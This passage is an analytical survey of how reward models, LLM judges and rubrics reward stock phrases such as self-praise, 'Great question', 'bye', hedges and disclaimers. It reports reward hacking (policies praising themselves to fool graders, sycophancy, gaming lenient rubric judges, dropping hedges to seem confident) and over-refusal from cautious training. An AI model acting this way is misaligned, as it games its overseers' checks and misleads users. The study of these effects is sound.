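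Such a filter can't distinguish deserved praise from automatic praise. An answer that opened with "That is an important question, because the two drugs interact" would lose its whole reward. A policy could also learn to get around the filter. "Sure. What a great question!" would pass because the first sentence is only "Sure." "You clearly know your way around a kitchen" would pass because it praises the user, not the question. Huang and colleagues credit the filter with preventing sudden jumps in reward and allowing longer training, but give no figures for its effect. The finished model gained 5.2 points on average across seven benchmarks of writing, emotional intelligence and instruction following, but that gain came from the whole training recipe.

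Other researchers have seen self-praise without the opening praise. Mahmoud and colleagues cite a rubric-trained system, built by He and colleagues, whose models fooled the grader by writing long evaluations of their own answers. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric‑Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) deliberately induced self-praise by adding 0.5 to an answer's score whenever a second judge detected it. A small Qwen model learned to get this bonus on both datasets, one of health questions and one of detailed instructions, while the first judge's score stalled or fell.

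The policy learned self-praise later than a favored tone or favored words. Such delays were longer for traits that rarely accompanied good answers early in training. Because the researchers created the bonus themselves, the experiment shows that a policy will learn to praise itself if rewarded for it, but not that ordinary judges reward self-praise.

### What people choose

A much larger source on human preferences is *The State of HUMAINE*, a report from Prolific, a company that recruits research participants. Each participant talks to two unnamed models about a subject they choose, then picks the better one. By June 2026 the project had collected 50,769 votes with a clear winner, on 51 models, from a pool of 23,707 people in Britain and the United States. Language models separately scored the conversations for traits such as sycophancy and "substance", Prolific's term for how well the model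 met the user's goal.

Prolific counts a "taste win" when the more effective answer won without relying on length or flattery, and a "cheap win" when a longer or more flattering answer won despite being less effective. Taste wins outnumbered cheap wins by 2.49 to 1, which is the basis for the claim that the crowd prefers substance to flattery. The ratio leaves out most votes. According to Prolific, surface traits decided 6.6% of contests in mid-2025, and taste wins led cheap wins by about 10 points. If those contests are the cheap wins, the two categories together made up less than a quarter of the votes.

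A second analysis estimates how having more of each trait than the other answer affects an answer's odds of winning. The figures below are odds ratios for an advantage of one standard deviation, a measure of the typical size of differences in that trait. The last column converts the adjusted ratio into how often the answer with more of the trait would win if the two were otherwise evenly matched.

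| Trait | Odds ratio, all votes pooled | Odds ratio, adjusted for each model's strength | Share of even contests won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substance | 1.49 | 1.28 | 56% |
| Sycophancy | 1.33 | 1.12 | 53% |
| Length | 0.94 | 0.96 | 49% |

People can prefer substance and still reward flattery, because an answer can have both. Suppose one answer has a standard deviation more substance and the other has a standard deviation more sycophancy. If the two effects simply combine, the odds in favor of the more substantial answer are 1.28/1.12, and it wins 53% of the time. But when two answers are equally substantial, the more sycophantic one wins 53% of the time. A reward model fitted to these votes would give a larger bonus for substance than for sycophancy, and training on its scores would push the policy toward both.

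A reward model that learned the pooled odds ratio of 1.33, rather than the adjusted ratio of 1.12, would push the policy further toward sycophancy. At β = 0.1, the formula for the optimal policy raises an odds ratio to the tenth power. The adjusted ratio would then multiply the odds of the more sycophantic of two otherwise equal answers by 3, and the pooled ratio would multiply them by 17. These multipliers depend on the same idealized assumptions as before, but they show why the difference between the two ratios matters more in training than in a single vote.

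Prolific's explanation of that difference is puzzling. It attributes about 60% of the pooled effect to weak models that happen to be sycophantic. Yet weak models lose more often, so their flattery should make sycophancy look less successful in the pooled votes. Pooling would exaggerate the reward only if the more sycophantic models were stronger on average, but Prolific reports that models that lean on flattery rank near the bottom. The adjusted figure may still be sound, but it does not fit Prolific's explanation for the rest of the pooled effect.

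A developer who watches only a leaderboard could miss the effect. When Prolific recalculated its ranking without the advantages of length, sycophancy and unfounded confidence, the new order correlated at 0.99 with the old one. If every model became more flattering at once, their relative positions would barely move. This has not happened so far, since newer models in the study are no more sycophantic than older ones.

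None of these figures measures the effect of "Great question" on its own. Prolific scores unfounded praise and agreement as one trait, and interprets the result as a reward for "being agreed with". Two friendlier traits did better, with adjusted odds ratios of 1.31 for genuine engagement and 1.21 for attention to the user's own situation. Both kept most of their advantage after Prolific also adjusted for substance. People may therefore prefer an answer that addresses the details of their question to one that compliments them on asking it.

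*Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and Li, 2025) uses votes on Chatbot Arena to study tone, extending an earlier analysis of formatting and length on the site. To separate a model's popularity from its cheerfulness, Arena, the organization that runs the site, counted the emojis in each answer and had Gemini 2.0 Flash sort the tone into five classes, from very negative to very positive. As Chen and colleagues point out, the analysis is observational, and positive answers may also be better ones. Tone is also much broader than praise. A cheerful answer that never mentions the question could count as very positive, so even a clear advantage for that class would not establish that voters like opening praise.

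### The return of "Good question"

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that flattered users too much. Users then found GPT-4o's successor, GPT-5, too cold, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates GPT-5 tone to sound warmer after user feedback*. In August OpenAI responded by deliberately adding praise to the model, announcing "small, genuine touches" such as "Good question" and "Great start". BGR's *AI Personality Changes* (2025) quotes the announcement, in which OpenAI said that these touches were "not flattery" and that internal tests had found no rise in sycophancy.

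Futurism's *Leave 4o Alone* remarks that OpenAI didn't explain how praising users' inputs differs from sycophancy. One possible answer is that praise is different from agreement. If the tests measured how often GPT-5 endorsed false beliefs, they could find no change while praise became more common. "Great start" is a harder case than "Good question", because it evaluates the user's work. Someone who hears it about a weak business plan may then spend money on it.

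Users complained about coldness, which a model can remedy in other ways, so the episode is not proof that they want the phrase, although some people take it that way. In *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer complained that "Great question!" was appearing in responses where it had been absent. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the real solution was to let users customize ChatGPT's style.

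Observers can also learn little about a company's reward models from a phrase the company chose. OpenAI has written on its alignment blog that reward models can learn sycophancy and superficial stylistic preferences from their training data. Someone who noticed ChatGPT saying "Good question" more often that August could have blamed such a preference, although OpenAI had itself announced the phrase.

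### How "bye" spread

The best evidence on courtesies at the end of an answer comes from an experiment with real users. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's chatbot, Meta AI, to earn heart emojis, which users attach to about one message in a thousand. They chose hearts because these correlated with users coming back. When the share of hearts on a new user's first day was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher.

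They trained a reward model on a million examples, each with up to ten turns of earlier conversation, the user's latest message, the chatbot's response and a label for whether it received a heart. They raised the share of responses with hearts to 10% so that the model saw enough of them. Given one response with a heart and one without, the reward model scored the first higher 85% of the time. Its average score also predicted the change in hearts from real users, with a correlation of 0.95 across ten versions of the chatbot, none of which had trained directly on hearts.

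Han and colleagues then trained a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters on three rewards, for helpfulness, safety and predicted hearts. In each round, the model wrote four answers to a prompt and learned from the best. They varied the weight on predicted hearts, kept the other two weights fixed, and tested each version on at least a million prompts from real users.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
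|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on predicted hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in the rate of hearts | none | +9.7% | +28% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |

Responses became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but their length hardly changed. The aggressive version also said goodbye to users who weren't leaving. When one user typed gibberish several times in a row, it answered nearly every message with "Bye!" and an offer to be there if needed. In another sample, from the comparison of the moderate version with the baseline, the chatbot answered a greeting by saying it had been nice chatting.

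In the reward model's training data, messages with "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive a heart. Han and colleagues attribute this to timing, because users generally give hearts at the end of a conversation, which is also when the chatbot says goodbye. For example, a satisfied user who is about to leave thanks the chatbot, the chatbot says goodbye, and the user gives that message a heart.

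The word "bye" can go with a doubled rate of hearts without causing any of them. Suppose a chatbot writes a million messages, 20,000 of them to users who are leaving. Among those 20,000, messages with and without "bye" are equally likely to receive a heart, and the same is true among the rest.

| Situation | Messages | Chance of a heart | Messages with "bye" | Expected hearts on those |
|---|---|---|---|---|
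| The user is leaving | 20,000 | 0.22% | 6,000 | 13.2 |
| Any other moment | 980,000 | 0.098% | 1,200 | 1.2 |
| All messages | 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 7,200 | 14.4 |

Messages with "bye" receive hearts 0.2% of the time, compared with 0.1% for messages in general, so a reward model that predicts hearts is right to use "bye" as a cue. The policy then goes wrong by adding "bye" to conversations that would otherwise have continued, as if the word itself caused hearts. The reward model had the earlier turns as input, so it could have learned that a goodbye goes with hearts only when the user is leaving, but it evidently did not learn this well enough.

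The goodbyes also explain little of the gain in hearts. Between the baseline and the aggressive version, the share of responses with "bye" rose by about 2 percentage points. If each additional goodbye doubled its response's chance of a heart, hearts would rise by only about 2%, but they rose by 28%. Most of the rest probably came from the warmer tone, especially in role-play, relationship advice and companionship, where hearts increased most. Shorter conversations could also have contributed, since a user who leaves one heart per conversation leaves more hearts per message when conversations are shorter.

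"Bye" also spread less than the formula for the optimal policy suggests. Moderate training multiplied its odds by about 2.8. If the weight on hearts were all that mattered, tripling that weight would cube the multiplier to about 22 and "bye" would appear in 14% of responses, but it appeared in 2.8%. The helpfulness reward may have limited its spread, and learning from the best of four answers restricts how far the policy can move in each round.

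While "bye" became more common, both versions trained on hearts ended their responses with questions such as "How can I help you further?" about half as often as the baseline did. Such a question invites the user to continue, so it rarely comes just before a heart. But the samples of unnecessary goodbyes contain many statements like "I'll be here if you need anything". The same training reduced offers of help phrased as questions and apparently encouraged them in farewells, so it is unsafe to treat all sign-offs as one habit.

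### "I hope this helps"

"I hope this helps!" ends an answer but not necessarily the conversation, so the result for "bye" may not apply to it. No published experiment appears to test whether people, reward models or LLM judges rate an answer differently when only this sentence is added or removed. There also seems to be no published count of how often models use it before and after preference training.

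Some researchers do write instructions against it, as the simulated user who objected to the phrase shows. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) has a judge rate from 1 to 7 whether an answer needed all its parts. A perfect answer has nothing that is "boilerplate, filler, or a pleasantry", so a judge that followed the scale strictly would lower the score for "I hope this helps!". But GPT-4 Turbo's preference for openers that promise help suggests that a judge's own preferences can differ from such a standard.

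Fine-tuning examples are a likely source of the sentence, but the only evidence is an analogy with other phrases, such as the apologies Meta found in its model-written data. The sentence could also come from ordinary web text, since people often end forum replies with it, where it makes sense because the writer can't be sure the advice fits the problem. If the sentence doesn't affect reward models' scores, preference training should leave it about as common as it was after fine-tuning.

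A test would be easy to run. A developer could count how often the closing sentence appears in the fine-tuning examples, in the chosen and rejected answers, and in the model's output at each stage, then delete it from some answers to make pairs that differ only in that sentence. Raters may tire of the sentence only with repetition, so it would be worth showing some of them twenty answers in a row that all end with it.

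## Hedges: wording that expresses uncertainty

In "I think a fresh egg sinks", the hedge "I think" signals that the reader should check the claim, without changing the claim itself. This signal is useful only if the model hedges its wrong answers more often than its right ones, and a hedge used this way is an informative hedge.

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 800 are right and 200 are wrong. If it hedges 90% of the right answers and 92% of the wrong ones, 904 answers contain a hedge and 184 of those are wrong. A hedged answer is then wrong about 20% of the time, roughly the same as the model's answers overall, so the hedge is a stock phrase. If the model instead hedges 10% of the right answers and 60% of the wrong ones, 200 answers contain a hedge and 120 of those are wrong. A hedged answer is now wrong 60% of the time, compared with 10% for an unhedged one. How much readers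 learn from a hedge depends on the ratio of the two rates, because a hedge multiplies the odds of an error by that ratio, which is about 1.02 in the first case and 6 in the second.

Data from *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) allow a rough version of this test. The researchers put 284 multiple-choice questions to nine models from the GPT, Llama 2 and Claude families, with 49 versions of the instructions. When a prompt contained only the question, 5% of answers had any wording about confidence. Most of the other versions asked for such wording. Across those, hedged answers were right 32% of the time, and answers that expressed certainty, such as with "I'm certain", were right 53% of the time. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

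Their other averages imply that the models hedged roughly 17% of their wrong answers and 10% of their right ones. A hedge therefore multiplied the odds that an answer was wrong by about 1.7, which makes it a weak sign of error. That figure may be too high for any single model. Two of the smaller models hedged more than they expressed certainty, and smaller models probably also made more mistakes, which would link hedges to errors in the pooled answers.

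### From over-hedging to overconfidence

Chat models hedge so often that people commonly assume reward models favor hedges. OpenAI's researchers gave a similar explanation in 2022 for InstructGPT, an early model trained on human feedback. They noticed that it sometimes answered a simple question by claiming that there was no single answer. When they asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could predict the result accurately, then listed factors such as the ball's size and outcomes ranging from knocking the pumpkin over to obliterating it. The researchers thought the pumpkin would probably explode.

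OpenAI's researchers suspected that their own instructions were partly responsible for the hedging. They had told raters to reward epistemic humility, or willingness to admit the limits of one's knowledge, so raters may have tended to choose answers that hedged, and the reward model may have learned to favor them too. This was a conjecture about a few examples, and the researchers did not count hedges or report how the reward model scored them.

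Two years later, Zhou and colleagues found the opposite tendency in an open reward model from the OpenAssistant project. They gave it 183 pairs of questions and replies, built from 30 common openings. The questions had the form "What is the capital of X?", and the replies consisted only of opening words, such as "I think it's". They also asked 25 people whether, after reading each opening, they would rely on the answer that followed or look it up.

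| Opening words | Average reward | How often people would rely on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain statement | 4.03 | 86% |
| Expression of certainty | 0.82 | 89% |
| Hedge | −1.86 | 10% |

By the Bradley-Terry formula, a score gap of 5.89 between plain and hedged openings means the plain one would win 99.7% of comparisons. The reward model also scored expressions of certainty well below plain statements, so it did not simply favor confidence. People trusted those two about equally. The test's weakness is that it scored fragments, which never named a capital. A reward model learns from complete answers, so these scores may be a poor guide to how it treats a hedge in a finished one.

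Zhou and colleagues then searched the preference data behind this reward model and found hedges in 4.47% of chosen texts and 5.02% of rejected ones. They conclude that raters are biased against uncertainty. But writers and models hedge more when they know less, so raters may have rejected hedged answers for being worse, a problem that counts of praise share. The difference is also small. If hedges in the two answers of a pair are independent, a hedged answer beats an unhedged one about 47% of the time. The reward model's penalty for hedges was far larger than the raters' apparent preference against them.

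Comparing models before and after training on human feedback suggests the same. OpenAI's davinci, which did not have this training, and text-davinci-002, a fine-tuned version, both used more hedges than expressions of certainty. Text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with reinforcement learning on human feedback, used more expressions of certainty than hedges. Llama 2 showed the same reversal between its original and chat versions, though the chat versions had also been fine-tuned.

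### Complete answers with and without a hedge

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, avoided the problem of fragments by testing complete answers. Their multiple-choice questions came from four collections covering school arithmetic, academic subjects, trivia with plausible wrong options, and a mixture of reasoning tasks. For each question, they wrote a right and a wrong answer, each in a plain form ("The answer is …") and a hedged form ("I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is …").

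A hedge should not always raise or always lower the score, so the researchers defined an ideal order:

right and plain ≥ right and hedged ≥ wrong and hedged ≥ wrong and plain

A reward model that followed this order would prefer right answers to wrong ones regardless of wording, and among wrong answers would prefer those that express doubt to those that sound confident. They tested five reward models: the OpenAssistant model that Zhou and colleagues had used, a newer one from AllenAI, and three from the Skywork family. The second column below gives the average over the four collections, and the last column gives the range.

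| Reward model | Preferred a hedged right answer to a plain wrong one | Accuracy lost through the hedge (percentage points) | Preferred a hedged wrong answer to a plain wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 40% | 9.4 | 27–39% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 28% | 30.6 | 2–10% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 53% | 23.1 | 3–24% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 52% | 22.6 | 6–63% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 46% | 27.1 | 1–10% |

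Adding a hedge to the right answer lowered reward models' accuracy by 22.6 points on average. Skywork-Llama-8B, which led a prominent ranking of reward models at the time, scored the right answer higher in about 73% of comparisons when both answers were plain. When the right answer had a hedge, that fell to 46%, which is below chance. The four newer models lost more accuracy than the old OpenAssistant model, so the bias has not gone away as reward models have improved.

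Ideally, a hedged wrong answer should rank above a plain one, but it nearly always ranked below. The one exception was AllenAI's model on the trivia questions, where it preferred the hedged wrong answer 62.6% of the time. Its preferences there also depended on whether it could identify the right answer. It preferred the plain version of the right answer 85% of the time when it could, and only 24% of the time when it could not. On arithmetic, it preferred the plain version more than 99% of the time in both cases. Whether a reward model favors or penalizes a hedge can therefore depend on the kind of question.

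Fein and colleagues also measured overconfidence with explicit labels. They attached "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to the right answer and recorded which label earned the highest score. In a well-calibrated reward model, the top-scoring label would be higher on questions where the model can identify the right answer. In the models tested, the label correlated only weakly with whether the model could do so, from 0.001 for the OpenAssistant model to 0.35 for Skywork-Llama-8B.

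The main result rests on a single hedge that casts doubt on the whole answer. The models might score "usually" or "probably" in the middle of a paragraph differently. The three Skywork models also share a training procedure, so their results are not independent evidence. Fein and colleagues did not train policies with the five models, but they found the penalty simple enough to reduce by editing the models' internal representations.

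### How LLM judges treat doubt

LLM judges show a similar leaning, though its size varies widely. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested five judges on answers to which GPT-4o had added hedges or expressions of certainty, drawn from the 20 most common phrases of each kind. People checked the edited answers. In the first task, the judge saw a question, a reference answer and a model's answer, and had to decide whether the model's answer was correct. In the second, it had to pick the correct answer from a pair. The table gives the judges' accuracy on GPT-4's correct answers in the first task and on all pairs in the second.

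| Judge | One answer: plain | One answer: hedged | Two answers: both plain | Two answers: only the correct one hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0% | 47.8% | 77.0% | 46.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.8% | 91.8% | 88.5% | 72.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6% | 77.4% | 77.3% | 58.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5% | 88.5% | 92.9% | 86.3% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 73.7% | 93.3% | 88.3% |

The smallest judge rejected about half of the correct answers that contained a hedge, even when given the reference answer. GPT-4 Turbo accepted slightly more correct answers with a hedge than without one. It strongly favored openers that promise help, though, so a judge with a strong bias about one kind of stock phrase may have only a weak bias about another. Most of the judges also marked down expressions of certainty, though less than hedges.

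Such a penalty can reverse the result of a comparison between models. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, GPT-4o won 58.6% of comparisons with the weaker GPT-3.5. Adding hedges only to GPT-4o's answers cut its win rate to 22.8%. A developer who used this judge to choose between two models could pick the weaker one because its answers contained fewer hedges.

Nine people did the single-answer task on a sample of 100 questions, three for each type of wording. They were right 87.3% of the time on plain answers and 87.0% on hedged ones. This shows that people can ignore a hedge when they only have to check an answer against a reference. Raters who produce preference data usually have no reference and must decide which answer is better overall, so the result does not show that they are neutral about hedges.

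The judges in this test date from 2024 or earlier, and the larger ones were generally less affected. *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025) later found the same leaning in job interviews. LLMs graded answers to ten interview questions, each in a confident and a hedged version with equivalent content, with 20 repetitions per version. The models favored the confident versions in both scores and hiring decisions. However, an employer might reasonably care about a candidate's confidence, so this preference is less clearly a mistake than marking a correct fact as wrong.

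### One hedge or caution throughout

There is some evidence that people dislike answers that hedge throughout. In an experiment in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), models received hidden instructions to answer either authoritatively or in a "cautious, defensive and uncertain way". One group of people scored the answers for quality, another marked errors and a third rated how assertive each answer sounded. Quality and assertiveness had a correlation of 0.68, and the cautious answers received the lowest quality scores.

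That correlation doesn't establish which caused the other, and the cautious instruction changed more than tone. It raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%. The researchers left refusals out of their main results, but other answers also lost content. When asked how to make sloe gin, one model gave a disclaimer about its limited knowledge and explained ordinary gin instead. A rater may have disliked that answer more for the missing recipe than for the lack of confidence.

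The errors that raters marked are better evidence that confident wording misleads them. When the researchers carefully checked a subset of the answers, they found that raters had missed factual errors, especially in assertive answers. Raters also marked more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, but the researchers found fewer in the cautious answers, perhaps because those were shorter and made fewer claims.

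The difference between a single hedge and general caution helps reconcile OpenAI's account of InstructGPT with the later measurements. The answer about the pumpkin avoided making a claim at all, which goes further than adding "I think" to one. Bharadwaj and colleagues also tested vagueness in whole answers, so those results don't apply to a single "I think". A reward model could easily penalize a doubtful opening and still overrate an answer that surveys every possibility, because a survey can look thorough.

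The instructions and questions also differed. OpenAI told its raters to reward humility, which could outweigh a dislike of hedges, and about 57% of the prompts in its dataset were open-ended writing and brainstorming. The later tests of reward models used short factual questions, for which a plain answer is usually best if it is right. None of these tests included InstructGPT's own reward model, so OpenAI's suspicion may have been correct for that model. But the reward models tested since then do not favor hedges, at least when the hedge comes before a short factual answer.

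### False confidence and evasion

*The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that if raters reject answers that admit uncertainty, the model learns to give answers that sound knowledgeable, whether or not they are likely to be right. The paper does not measure this effect, but the formula for the optimal policy shows how large it could be.

Take the model that is right 80% of the time and hedges 10% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones. Suppose that the reward model subtracts 0.3 for any hedge, or else adds 0.3, without regard to whether the answer is right. At β = 0.1, training divides or multiplies the odds of a hedge by about 20. If the answers themselves don't change, the results are as follows:

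| | Answers with a hedge | Hedged answers that are wrong | Unhedged answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 60% | 10% |
| After a penalty of 0.3 | 2% | 76% | 19% |
| After a bonus of 0.3 | 75% | 26% | 3% |

The penalty nearly doubles the errors among unhedged answers, although the model's overall accuracy is unchanged. The remaining hedges are reliable warnings, but there are too few to matter. With the bonus, unhedged answers become very trustworthy, but three-quarters of answers contain a hedge, and most of the hedged answers are right. Either way, readers lose much of the information that the original hedges gave them.

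Penalizing hedges makes statistical sense for a reward model that can't check facts, because a hedged answer in this example is six times as likely to be wrong as an unhedged one. But as with "bye", the policy can change the wording without improving the answer, and dropping "I'm not sure" is easier than getting the answer right.

Zhou and colleagues found that false confidence can worsen users' later decisions. Participants played 50 rounds of a quiz about little-known capitals, in which an imaginary assistant called Marvin suggested answers. In each round, they either relied on Marvin, gaining a point if the answer was right and losing one if it was wrong, or looked up the answer for no points. When Marvin hedged only its wrong answers, participants made the right choice 97% of the time. For another group, Marvin expressed certainty about five wrong answers during the first 20 rounds. That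 group made the right choice in only 86% of the later rounds, even though Marvin's wording was accurate by then.

A third group saw Marvin hedge five right answers in the first 20 rounds and recovered to 98% once the wording became accurate. Each group had only 25 people, but the results suggest that users forgive unnecessary hedges more readily than confident mistakes. In the separate test of opening words, participants trusted plain statements almost as much as expressions of certainty, so a model that stops hedging will seem sure of everything it says.

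The argument against rewarding every hedge is that it teaches models to evade questions. "There are many factors to consider" is rarely false, and rewarding such wording weakens the incentive to work out an answer. The pumpkin reply and the jump in refusals when researchers told models to be cautious both show this result. Evasion also protects a model from blame while leaving the user to work out the answer.

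Both objections apply to rewards that ignore whether the answer is right. The ideal order that Fein and colleagues propose avoids them, because a hedge costs a little on a right answer and gains a little on a wrong one. If p is the model's chance of being right, c the cost and g the gain, a hedge increases the expected reward when

(1 − p) · g > p · c, which means p < g / (g + c)

If hedging lowers the reward for a right answer by 0.1 and raises the reward for a wrong answer by 0.3, it raises the expected reward when the model's chance of being right is below 75%. In most of the tests, however, the reward models scored the plain wrong answer higher than the hedged one. Hedging then never raises the expected reward, however unsure the model is.

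Training on questions with checkable answers doesn't automatically solve this. According to *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025), the standard form of this training rewards declining to answer no more than answering wrongly, so a model loses nothing by guessing. The paper tested eleven leading models by telling them the penalty for a wrong answer, allowing them to decline, and asking them to maximize their expected score. The models almost never declined, even as the penalty grew, and soon scored worse than they would have by declining every question. Declining differs from hedging, but both depend on recognizing when an answer is likely to be wrong.

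Developers can also ask a judge to reward confidence only when it is warranted. The grading instructions in *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) give the top rating to answers that are correct and confident, or that indicate precisely where they may be mistaken. Answers that contain subtle mistakes and express doubt without specifying what is in doubt get a lower rating. These instructions would count against the evasive answer about the pumpkin, but applying them requires a judge that can find the mistakes.

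*Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) proposes adding a penalty for questions with a fixed set of options. The penalty is the distance between the probability the model gives its chosen option and the outcome, which is 1 if the option is right and 0 if it is wrong. This requires known answers, which open-ended questions usually lack, so the paper suggests using the agreement among several answers or several models instead.

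Another flaw in the proposed penalty is that it would reward overconfidence. If a model has a 70% chance of being right and gives its option a probability of 70%, its expected penalty is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.42. If it claims 100%, the expected penalty is only 0.30. Squaring the distance corrects this, because the expected penalty for giving 70% falls to 0.21, while the penalty for claiming 100% stays at 0.30.

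## Disclaimers: safety warnings and advice to see a professional

A disclaimer concerns harm or responsibility, unlike a hedge, which concerns how likely a claim is to be wrong. A model can be certain that ibuprofen relieves headaches and still be right to warn people with stomach ulcers not to take it. Some disclaimers state the model's limits, such as "I am not a doctor". Others refer the reader to a professional, such as "see a doctor if the pain gets worse". Studies that count only one of these kinds can reach very different results from studies that count both.

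The value of a disclaimer depends on the question. If someone with a fever and a stiff neck asks which stretches would help, advice to get urgent medical help matters more than any stretch, because those symptoms together can mean meningitis. If someone asks how long a cold lasts, ending the answer with "See a doctor if you get much worse" does no harm and takes a second to read. But someone who has just burned a hand on a pan needs to hold it under cool running water for about 20 minutes, and opening the answer with a paragraph about the limits of AI and the importance of professional care delays treatment.

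A rater could sensibly favor the disclaimer in the first case, ignore it in the second and object to it in the third. A reward model that gave every disclaimer the same bonus would therefore score some of these answers wrongly.

### Reassurance in answers to hostile prompts

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), a paper from Anthropic, describes an early case of safety wording that spread through training. The researchers used people's judgments to train a model to be helpful, but had another language model judge harmlessness. That model read two answers to a prompt and one of 16 written principles, such as an instruction to choose the less harmful answer, and gave a probability that each answer was the better one. The researchers trained a reward model on about 183,000 of these comparisons and 135,000 human ones, then trained the policy on the reward model's scores.

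Overtrained models were too harsh toward people who wrote hostile prompts, or added boilerplate such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of their answers to such prompts. When someone asked whether white people are superior to other races, the model correctly said no and explained why, but then told the user, "You are valued and worthy exactly as you are", and offered to listen. This is reassurance rather than a warning, but it came from the same effort to make answers safe.

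Bai and colleagues explain the boilerplate as over-optimization, but they don't identify which principle rewarded the reassurance. It may have been the instruction to choose the most "thoughtful, respectful and cordial" response. The phrase may also have come from the earlier fine-tuning examples, which a model produced by rewriting its own answers according to another set of principles. One of those principles was to say what a caring friend or therapist would say. A preference for reassurance among human raters is a less likely source, because they compared responses only for helpfulness.

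The researchers made three changes that seemed to improve the answers:

1. They rewrote some of the principles to discourage overreaction. In the published list, three of the 16 do this, including one against answers that are "too preachy, obnoxious, or overly-reactive".
2. They drew a principle at random for each comparison instead of using the same one throughout, which made the reward model's scores more robust.
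3. They made the labels less extreme. Where the labeling model simply chose an answer, they used its probabilities in place of all-or-nothing labels. Where it reasoned step by step first, its probabilities came out close to 0 or 1, so they limited them to between 40% and 60%.

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, if the labeling model gives an answer containing a phrase a 99% chance of being better than an otherwise equal answer without it, the reward model learns a bonus of 4.6 for the phrase. The 60% limit on labels reduces that bonus to 0.41. At β = 0.1, this would still multiply the odds of the phrase by about 58, so the limit weakens this kind of bias without removing it. Bai and colleagues judged all three changes by reading samples and do not report how often the boilerplate appeared before or after.

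Anthropic's earlier models had instead learned from human raters to refuse with a canned line such as "I can't answer that". The researchers had asked those raters to choose the more harmless answer, and a refusal is always harmless. They think this instruction probably filled the preference data with evasive answers. For later tests, they told people to prefer answers that explained the problem with a request. OpenAI's researchers similarly suspected that their instructions to raters contributed to InstructGPT's hedging.

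### Rubrics that reward warnings

A rubric can deliberately reward a disclaimer. HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of 5,000 medical conversations, uses rubrics written by physicians. One rubric item, for a question about neck pain, deducts 5 points from an answer that doesn't advise seeking professional help if the symptoms worsen. An answer's score is its points divided by the total positive points available. If that total were 40, leaving out the advice would lower the score by 0.125. With that score as the reward and β at 0.1, the formula for the optimal policy would multiply the odds of including the advice by about 3.5, which would raise its frequency from, for example, 25% of answers to 54%.

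The neck-pain item is sensible because it requires a referral with a condition attached, which tells the reader when to act. But a lenient judge might also accept "Please consult a doctor", which would fit any question. Judges do make this kind of mistake. Mahmoud and colleagues examined 53,447 cases in which a judge gave credit that stronger judges unanimously rejected. In 36% of them, the judge had given full credit when only part of a requirement was met.

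Those cases come from their experiments at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, separately on medical and scientific questions, each with its own rubric. In each field, either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B) applied the rubrics during training. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which took no part in the training, then graded the results. On medical answers, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of criteria and the strong judge on 92%.

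With the weak judge, much of the improvement was false. By the end of medical training, the whole panel rejected 65% of the credits the policy had newly gained, up from 39% near the start. With the strong judge, the rejection rate stayed between 15% and 21%. Even a judge that applies a rubric correctly can reward poor answers if the rubric leaves out what makes them poor.

To find out what the rubrics reward, Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model sort 12,956 criteria from 500 medical prompts. Criteria for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, carried 90.2% of the weight, and criteria about errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. The table shows how often answers met each kind of criterion before and after training with the strong judge. The last column is the change multiplied by the weight, which is how much each kind added to the overall score.

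| What the criterion checks | Share of weight | Met before training | Met after training | Points added to the overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A specific fact | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% | 6.2 |
| A list of items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% | 3.2 |
| Style | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% | 0.6 |
| A disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% | 2.9 |
| Absence of unwanted content | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% | −0.3 |
| Correctness | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% | 0.1 |
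| Mention of a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% | 0.8 |

Scores on disclaimer criteria improved more than scores on any other kind. These criteria carry about a twelfth of the weight but account for more than a fifth of the total 13.5-point gain. One likely reason is that stock advice to consult a healthcare provider is easier to learn than specific facts.

The panel preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's on 85.8% of prompts when it judged with the rubric, but preferred the original's on 78.4% when it judged without it. On a scale from 1 to 7, the trained model's training raised completeness from 4.56 to 5.63, but factual correctness fell from 4.85 to 4.00 and conciseness from 5.71 to 2.80. Its answers were nearly three times as long as the original's and contained more false claims.

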